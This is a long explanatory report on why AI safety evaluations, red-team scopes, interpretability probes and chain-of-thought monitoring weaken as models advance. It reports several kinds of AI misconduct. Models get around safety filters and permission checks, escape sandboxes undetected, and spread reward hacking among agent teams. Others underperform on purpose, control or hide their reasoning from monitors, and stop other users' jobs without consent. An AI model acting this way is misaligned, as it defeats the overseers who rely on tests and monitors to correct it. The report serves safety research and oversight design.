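Test awareness is harder to spot, because a model doesn't always mention it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and reran its behavioral audits. Some kinds of misaligned behavior increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that awareness isn't distorting the results much yet. The experiment measured behavior, and a model that behaves better during tests isn't necessarily hiding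 any skills. Still, a model would have to recognize a test before it could choose to hide a skill.

Some behavior is also too rare for tests to catch. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance, but it found the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. A test of 1,000 independent runs has only about a 10% chance of showing a behavior that happens once in 10,000 runs.

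Testers also increasingly depend on the models they are testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company found no sign of dangerous goals in the model and doesn't think using it this way created a significant risk. But it warns that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

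### Harder tests, outcome trials or trend indices

Harder tests are the most direct remedy for saturation. Once they exist, a developer can run them on every new model and compare the results. But they are getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR staff member, considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists complete each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

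A company that trains frontier models can easily spend a million dollars, so time is the bigger obstacle. Twenty specialists could finish those 3,200 hours in four working weeks, but somebody has to design and check the tasks first. The example is already out of date, because the leading models' time horizon is now longer than 32 hours. Readers of the essay suggested testing models on problems that nobody has solved, so that human ability doesn't limit how hard the test can be. But each problem works only until someone publishes the solution, because later models may learn it in training.

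Outcome trials come much closer to measuring what a safeguard is meant to prevent, but they often take months, while developers release new models every few weeks or months. METR's first study of whether AI makes programmers more productive found no significant gain, but the method later became less reliable, and METR began to consider surveys and observational data instead. Trials suit biology better than hacking, because in biology people still do most of the physical work and a result may stay relevant for longer.

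A trend index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, links old tests to new ones through models that took both, so researchers can place models that took different tests on one scale. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 50% on a new one. By the formula given earlier, the new test is 2.2 units harder on the ability scale. Model B, tested only on the new one, scores 80%, which puts it 1.4 units above A. B would therefore score about 97% on the old test.

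The link is only as precise as A's score on the old test. If A had scored 99%, its position would be very uncertain, and so would the position of every later model measured from it. Testers should therefore introduce a new test while models still fail a fair share of the old one. Anthropic left this too late with its cyber tests, which were all saturated by February.

An index can show that a model is better without showing what it can now do. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that benchmark scores mostly just rank models, because a small increase in score may mean a very large gain in real ability or almost none. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Converting Epoch's index into METR's hours gave estimated task lengths, at an 80% success rate, that were 33 times as long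 as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to use such an index to predict how much ordinary research AI can do. It matters less for hacking, where a program either breaks into a system or doesn't, as in METR's automatically scored tasks. Being on trend also doesn't show that a model is safe. Anthropic described Mythos 5's AI-research capabilities as on the "expected trendline", which is useful evidence against a sudden jump, but capabilities that rise steadily will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

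Developers should use hard, realistic tests for hacking and repeated trials for biology. They should use an index to tell when a new model has advanced enough to need either. Outside assessors can check the developer's reading of the results, but readers have to take some of that checking on trust. For example, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

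The METR essay predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models. Better tests can delay that point, but they can't rule out dangerous abilities in a model that has them. The developer of such a model has to show that its safeguards work, and how well it can show this depends on what it lets testers try.

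## Red-team scopes drawn for chatbots

Before outside testers attack a model, they and the developer agree on a scope. It sets which version of the model the testers get, how much of its workings they can see, what tools they may use and how long they have. It also sets what sort of attacker they should imagine, what counts as success and what is off limits. Each choice depends on what people believe the model can do. When models only answered questions, testers mostly needed to learn what a model would say to a persistent stranger, and they could do that with a chat window and a few weeks.

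### A scope from 2024 beside one from 2026

OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, to test GPT-4o, which it released in 2024. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a very different exercise, which the nonprofit research lab and OpenAI agreed to in November 2026. The GPT-4o entries on the attacker, success and limits are inferences from how OpenAI set up the testing.

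| Part of the scope | GPT-4o, 2024 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshots from different stages of training and safety work | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Access | Conversations with the model | Raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, safety case documents |
| Tools | An internal testing tool, then the iPhone app | OpenAI's on-site equipment, plus some of Transluce's own software and tests |
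| Time | Early March to late June | Six weeks |
| Attacker imagined | Mainly a person using the app | The model itself, which may deceive, manipulate or cheat |
| Success | Finding a risk that OpenAI could then measure and reduce | Finding out what OpenAI's own tests catch and miss |
| Out of bounds | In practice, whatever the tool and the app did not reach | Publishing results on internal-only models |

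Testers in 2026 see far more of the model but have less time with it. The two exercises also differ in aim, since Transluce will mostly examine OpenAI's tests, while the GPT-4o testers attacked the model directly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a closer match to red-teaming. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying, among other things, whether evaluations can get a model to subvert its developer's controls.

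OpenAI considered agents in 2024. A forum post titled *GPT-4o system card* quotes the company as saying that METR and Apollo checked the model's autonomous abilities after the text-only version was released, with METR using a simple agent on long tasks. Testing after release made sense for a chatbot, but a developer that did the same today might run its agents internally for months before anyone outside tested them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

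### What one model answering one user leaves out

A chatbot tester can judge each answer by itself, but an agent may take thousands of actions before anybody checks them. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a serious violation and the actions are independent. A conversation with 20 replies then has a 0.2% chance of containing a violation. A run of 17,000 actions, about as many as Hugging Face counted, has an 82% chance. If violations come in clusters, the 82% figure is lower, but a short conversation is still a poor sample of a long run.

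Agents also read one another's work, and a tester playing a single user never supplies that input. Three studies from the fall of 2026 give some idea of its effects.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

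They ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for the older Opus 4.1. In another task, the agents built a news recommender meant to keep misinformation out of its top 50 articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester who tried only the news task might have concluded that teams of Mythos Preview agents were nearly as safe as a single agent.

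Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its assigned module, so teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models and fell to about 4 once the researchers controlled for those behaviors. The same behaviors explained much less of the gap in the news task. Peer review and group chats didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that could change any part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary work.

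Cheating can also spread through a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Working alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated anyway. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

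Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer screened the work. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%.

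Cheating didn't always spread in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and on the networks' second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Part of the effect also occurred without a group. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases, even with an empty record, when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in only 4 of 68. Since Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, the study provides little evidence of how often such an outbreak would start in real work.

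Even so, Vaid's recommendation that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work is good, and it is easy to follow, since the shared record in these experiments was just a file.

Agents working for different people cause other problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In the computing scenarios, Opus 5 teams that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run,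 while Opus 5 agents never did.

Testing each agent with its own user would probably have missed these failures, because Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle one at a time. Many failures came from timing. In scenarios where agents placed a group order or booking, the agent that completed it had been sent the relevant request at least 94% of the time, but had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Better instructions can close such gaps. In the clinic, they raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The researchers mostly measured how well users were served, so their figures are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than about how poorly single-agent tests predict group behavior.

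### The test environment as a safeguard

Testers often switch off a model's filters to find out what it can do. This is safe only if the model can't leave the test environment, which is an assumption about its capabilities. If that assumption is wrong, the version that gets out is the one with the fewest protections. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model left its sandbox.

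In October OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) attributes the decision to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

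Cutting the internet connection removes the most obvious way for a test to harm outsiders. It also makes the training less realistic, so developers will learn less about how a model treats live websites. The restriction has to end eventually, because an agent needs access to real systems to do useful work. The plan in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* relies on sandboxes during research, then on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model.

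OpenAI now also tests its containment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in August the company was investing in automated tests that use models to probe its security boundaries with simulated attacks. By November, its strongest models were testing the containment continually. This is a large improvement on checking a sandbox once, but it assumes that the testing model is about as capable as the contained one and performs as well as it can. Each new, stronger model weakens the first assumption until that model is also used for testing.

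The third change is a central way to halt models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks model jobs across the company's research infrastructure and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a job needs permission each time it requests more output from the model, and the system refuses once somebody has marked the job as stopped. All such requests are also, rightly, refused by default if the control system fails, is switched off or is tampered with.

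Thirty-five seconds is short but not negligible. If the "few hours" of the Hugging Face attack were three, the agents took about 55 actions every 35 seconds. But detection matters much more, because the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor decides to stop the job. OpenAI took days to trace that attack to its own testing, and until then a faster halt would have made no difference.

### Time, access and control of the scope

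METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 than it had for earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates. Both accounts can be true, because testers can receive every version and still have only a few days to test them. They may then learn less than they would from a month with a single version.

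Exact figures for 2026 are scarce. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but gives no number of days for either. METR has also tried separating the work from release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, in an exercise that METR designed to repeat periodically. This reduces the pressure of a launch, though the developers still approved which private information METR could publish.

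OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

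The developer still mostly controls the scope. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR will have more freedom within its boundaries. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it will set its own priorities within one selected training run. Neither agreement lets the testers follow a problem into a part of the company it doesn't cover.

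Neither METR nor Transluce accepts money from the developer for this work, so payment is less of a concern than the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. One of the models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and under a ban like this the public would not see an assessor's findings about it. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

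### When a narrow scope is right, and how to widen it

Narrow scopes have advantages. If testers use the same tools and time limits for each model, they can compare one model with the next, at least until models score near the maximum. Clear boundaries also give testers some legal protection. Experts in fields such as biological weapons are rare, so a developer has good reason to give them a precise question.

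Testing groups of agents is expensive too. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, or some 46 million per scenario. Running every arrangement once, one after another, takes about 370 hours. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but most academic groups can't, so developers would need to supply the computing for wider scopes.

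Red-teamers can use a wide range of methods to study a narrow question. OpenAI says it lets outside labs apply their own methods to a particular capability, and for GPT-5 the topics included long-running autonomy and deception. A sensible compromise would keep a small fixed set of tests for comparison and leave the rest of the testing time open.

A rule for widening the scope would have to name its triggers. The most useful ones are changes in how people run the model: longer runs, new tools, larger teams of agents, or access to live systems. If a developer starts using teams of nine agents, testers should get teams of nine too. An unexpected escape or break-in should also widen the scope at once, including for models still in training.

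The rule would also need a way to decide how much access is enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. The access required could then depend on the claim. For example, a company that says its models have never tried to subvert controls during internal use would have to show assessors the records of that use or withdraw the claim.

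Someone other than the developer should settle disputes about red-team scope, because the developer has the most to lose from a bad result. Until an independent body exists to do this, Transluce's terms offer an easier substitute. Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A developer could still refuse access, but readers would know which questions the testers couldn't investigate.

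## Interpretability and monitoring claims carried over to newer models

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives its assessors raw chains of thought, which are very informative if a model writes down what it is trying to do. Researchers have good evidence that models often do this, but that evidence comes from particular models. Interpretability findings are likewise limited to the model studied, the inputs it was given and the measurement method used.

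### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model nearly always prefers it to "John".

The researchers traced the behavior to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name. Researchers call a group of parts that work together like this a circuit.

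To test the explanation, the team replaced the output of every head outside the 26 with its average over similar sentences, which removed the information about these particular names. The model still kept 87% of its original preference for the right name. The team also disabled the name movers and found that backup heads took over much of their function. So if switching off part of a model changes little, researchers can't conclude that the part was doing nothing.

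Later work found the same general algorithm in somewhat larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small, and found that the model reuses most of it for a different task, naming the color of an object. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found similar algorithms in Pythia models of different sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and at different stages of training. But the heads that carried out a given step could change during training. The most important name mover in GPT-2 small is in its tenth layer, but neither that location nor the 87% figure carries over to other models.

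Even within GPT-2 small, the explanation depended on the inputs. Nainani and colleagues (2024) tried sentences that repeated both names, where the algorithm as first described should have failed. The circuit still worked because the heads were also doing something the original account had missed. Separately, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for how well a circuit accounts for a model's behavior are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers disable the rest of the model.

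### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Monitoring usually needs something quicker than a full circuit. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from these numbers whether something is true of the text or the model, for instance that the model is being deceptive. For a list of activations x, a typical probe computes:

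P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by fitting the formula to labeled examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested it on more realistic cases in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as the model hiding insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The probe transferred well to new data, but the researchers still considered its performance too weak for a robust defense.

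In early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers preparing probes for Gemini found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. Agents produce very long records, so a probe that developers validated on short chats may fail where they most need it.

Developers can't simply move a probe to a new model. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in each list of activations and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so a probe fitted to one won't run on the other. Even models with lists of equal length learn to use the numbers differently. Developers can reuse the training examples and the procedure, but they have to fit a new probe and measure its errors.

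A sparse autoencoder, a more ambitious tool, is a small neural network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as a city or a request for something illegal. Nobody has to choose the ideas in advance, which makes the tool very attractive to anyone looking for dangers they haven't thought of.

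In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including disguised requests unlike the training examples. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a small group of the autoencoder's patterns could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders, even when examples were scarce or mislabeled. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of this research, though it still saw a use for sparse autoencoders in exploring what a model has learned.

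Sparse autoencoders sometimes transfer between closely related models. Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. The autoencoders worked well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but poorly for an early Gemma model, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training. A developer couldn't have known whether an autoencoder would transfer without testing it.

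### Written reasoning, from July 2025 to December 2026

An overseer can monitor a model's chain of thought by reading the text, without access to activations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons to expect this to work. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so on a hard task it has to write down intermediate steps and use them as working memory. Models also tend to write out their plans on easier tasks, when they don't need to, but this tendency is a weaker basis for safety because training can remove it.

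Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile, for three reasons. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable text without behaving any better. Heavy reinforcement learning may make the text less readable, and new designs may let models reason without text at all. They therefore recommended using monitoring alongside other methods, and asked developers to measure and report how well it works. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice calls for developers to file these reports with the AI Office.

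Developers have already broken the condition about rewards by accident. In some training of recent OpenAI models, the AI graders that set the rewards could see the chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes similar mistakes by Anthropic with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no evidence that the error had damaged monitorability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

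*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposed three kinds of test for measuring monitorability. In the first, testers change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In the second, they check whether the monitor can work out which method the model used. In the third, they check whether it can tell if the result has some property, such as involving cheating. The score is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

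The value of written reasoning to monitors already varied between models in January 2026. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, access to GPT-5's reasoning increased by more than 50 percentage points the rate at which monitors caught it doing a secret side task. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, but monitors also caught it very often from its actions alone.

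OpenAI's March paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* describes a test in which models solved real tasks under instructions about what could appear in their reasoning. The models mostly failed to follow those instructions. OpenAI called this good news, because models that can't control their reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. Control also got worse with more training after the first stage. But as The Decoder noted, the researchers didn't know why control was so poor, and they hadn't tested whether further training aimed at it could improve it. They recommended measuring control in future models.

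That recommendation proved wise within six months. In September, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The table below combines OpenAI's figures on control, reproduced in the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, with AISI's December results, reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

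| Measurement | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed about what to write, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% | GPT-6 Astra 60.9% |
| Hardest math solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes at most | GPT-6 Astra, about 40 minutes |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | Claude Mythos 5.2, 45% |

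In the sandbox test, AISI told the models to escape and used a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, and caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test shows what the model could do when told to escape, but AISI published no figures on how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

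The math result may be too high if Astra saw similar problems in training. An outside group tested a wider set of tasks for *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* and put the model's limit without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end of that range is more than twice the group's earlier median forecast, which was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Researchers disagree about what caused the decline. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked it to recurrent depth, a design in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence and says the model uses only a little recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else probably contributed.

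In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied the causes more closely. Models that predict text better after pretraining or have certain design changes can do more without writing down their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The March study had found that control fell with more post-training, so a developer relying on it would have expected the opposite. Both findings can be correct for the models and training methods each team studied.

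AISI interviewed 25 experts for a May report on how oversight might get worse. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse without intervention.

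### How the claim becomes evidence of safety

In a system card, developers can use a model's written reasoning as evidence about its intentions. They run the model through many tasks, have a monitor read the reasoning, and report how often the monitor finds deception or sabotage. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI used such findings as key evidence that Astra is well aligned, in the same document that reported a decline in monitorability.

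A clean monitoring record is weaker evidence when the monitor catches fewer cases. Suppose a monitor finds no sabotage in 10,000 independent runs. If it would catch 90% of cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 3,000. If it would catch only 30%, the developer can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The developer could write "no sabotage found" in the system card in both cases, so readers also need the monitor's catch rate for the current model.

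A safety case makes this dependence easier to see because it sets out each step of the argument. A developer might claim that its agents can't sabotage research unnoticed. That claim holds only if sabotage takes written reasoning, the writing reveals the plan, the monitor recognizes it, and somebody acts in time. Astra is better at reasoning without writing it down, which weakens the first step, and better at controlling what it writes, which weakens the second. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes fully rigorous cases as an aspiration.

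OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads actions as well as reasoning, so the loss is smaller than the figures on reasoning alone suggest. Tomek Korbak, who was at OpenAI when it studied these effects, said that monitors that read both still work reliably. But they help less if a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because the model may take no suspicious action. OpenAI concedes in its card that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. It also warns that further declines would soon reduce confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehavior. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that confidence should already have fallen, and the card's own results support this for deliberate underperformance.

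### How far findings generalize

Some patterns do hold across models. The name-copying algorithm in GPT-2 small also appears in larger models, and METR found that when a monitor can't see an agent's reasoning, the ratio between the agent's time horizon and the monitor's helps predict whether the agent will complete a side task without being caught. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better can consistently do more without written reasoning. If this relationship holds, a developer could estimate before the later stages of training how much a model will be able to do without written reasoning. It would also strengthen the case for using pretraining loss as an early warning.

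Researchers who trust such patterns can reasonably say that testing every model from scratch wastes effort. They don't need to rediscover that models use text as working memory, and a good test designed for one model usually works on the next. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets in April, which makes the tests much easier to repeat.

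The case for fresh validation is stronger when a developer needs a specific figure, such as how many cases of sabotage its monitor will miss this month. A trend is a good guide to which claims are likely to fail next, but it can't provide that figure. Astra's unwritten reasoning far exceeded a forecast based on data up to April 2026, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave very different results in METR's tests.

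The decline may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It is unknown whether the method would work on a model like Astra, and a developer that tried it would have to measure monitorability again.

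### What to rerun for each new model

Planted cases with known answers are the best place to start. Testers have the new model misbehave in simulated tasks, mix these runs with harmless ones, and count how many of the misbehaving runs the monitor catches. A monitor that catches all 30 planted cases could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, and one that catches all 300 could miss up to about 1%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among its tests. Recorded incidents are realistic, but most come from older models, so developers should add cases that the new model produced.

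Developers also need error rates on current data, because planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. In one evaluation, AISI checked its monitor against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, and treated the monitor's total as a lower bound. Developers need to measure false alarms too, since these can far outnumber real detections when harmful runs are rare. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs but wrongly flags 1% of the others, then in a million runs it will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. To handle this, OpenAI uses probes, which take little compute, as a first layer, and passes suspicious runs to AI reviewers and then to people. It also audits current internal traffic.

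Finally, testers should check whether the model can control the signal the monitor relies on. They can instruct it to leave something out of its reasoning, compare its behavior when it is and isn't told about the monitor, and measure what it can do without written reasoning. They should test reasoning of several lengths, because AISI found that even recent models have trouble keeping something out over tens of thousands of words. Probes need a similar test, since a model might learn to alter its activations, particularly if a developer trains it against the probe.

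These checks may take longer than a release schedule allows. AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent before the system card came out, so the card listed this as a limitation. A developer in this position can still release the model, but it shouldn't substitute the previous model's results for the missing ones. If the new model can control its reasoning, a transcript that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence of good intentions, and the developer should limit what the model can access until another monitor has passed the same tests.

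## Why safeguards go unexamined

People often notice when a safeguard's assumption about AI capabilities starts to fail. Bommasani and colleagues warned California in June 2025 about relying on training compute alone, but legislators kept writing the same compute threshold into new laws. Direct evidence from AI policy supports some explanations for this, while others rest mainly on experience in fields such as health insurance and spaceflight.

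### Policy drift

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) argued that American social programs had come to protect people less, even though Congress had repealed few of them. Many scholars in the early 2000s took the small number of repeals as a sign that the programs had survived decades of attack. But work and family life had changed, and the programs covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Hacker called this "drift", meaning a change in a policy's effects without much change in its structure. For example, a minimum wage that isn't indexed to inflation buys less each year.

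Hacker's clearest example is ERISA, a 1974 law on employee benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and the exemption increasingly hindered states' efforts to help the growing number of uninsured people. Employers could keep benefiting just by stopping Congress from revising the clause.

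Stopping a revision is much easier than passing a repeal. Suppose a bill has to get through five stages, such as committees, floor votes and a signature, with a 70% chance at each. It has a 0.7^5, or about 17%, chance of passing. Someone who wants a repeal needs such a bill to pass, while someone content to let the old wording lose its effect, which is called drift, only needs a revision to fail, and that happens about 83% of the time. Voters also find it harder to tell who blocked a revision than who passed a repeal, as Galvin and Hacker (2020) point out in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. They add that drift doesn't require deliberate blocking, since legislators may have other priorities.

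Hacker expects drift where officials have little room to reinterpret a policy and the political system makes formal change hard. A compute threshold leaves regulators almost no room to reinterpret it, because they can't read "greater than 10^26" as 10^25. Formal change is also hard in Congress, which has considered many AI bills but enacted little, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The EU's threshold should drift less, because the European Commission can itself change the number.

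The effect of the American threshold has changed as training has become more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but warns that the threshold will need repeated updates.

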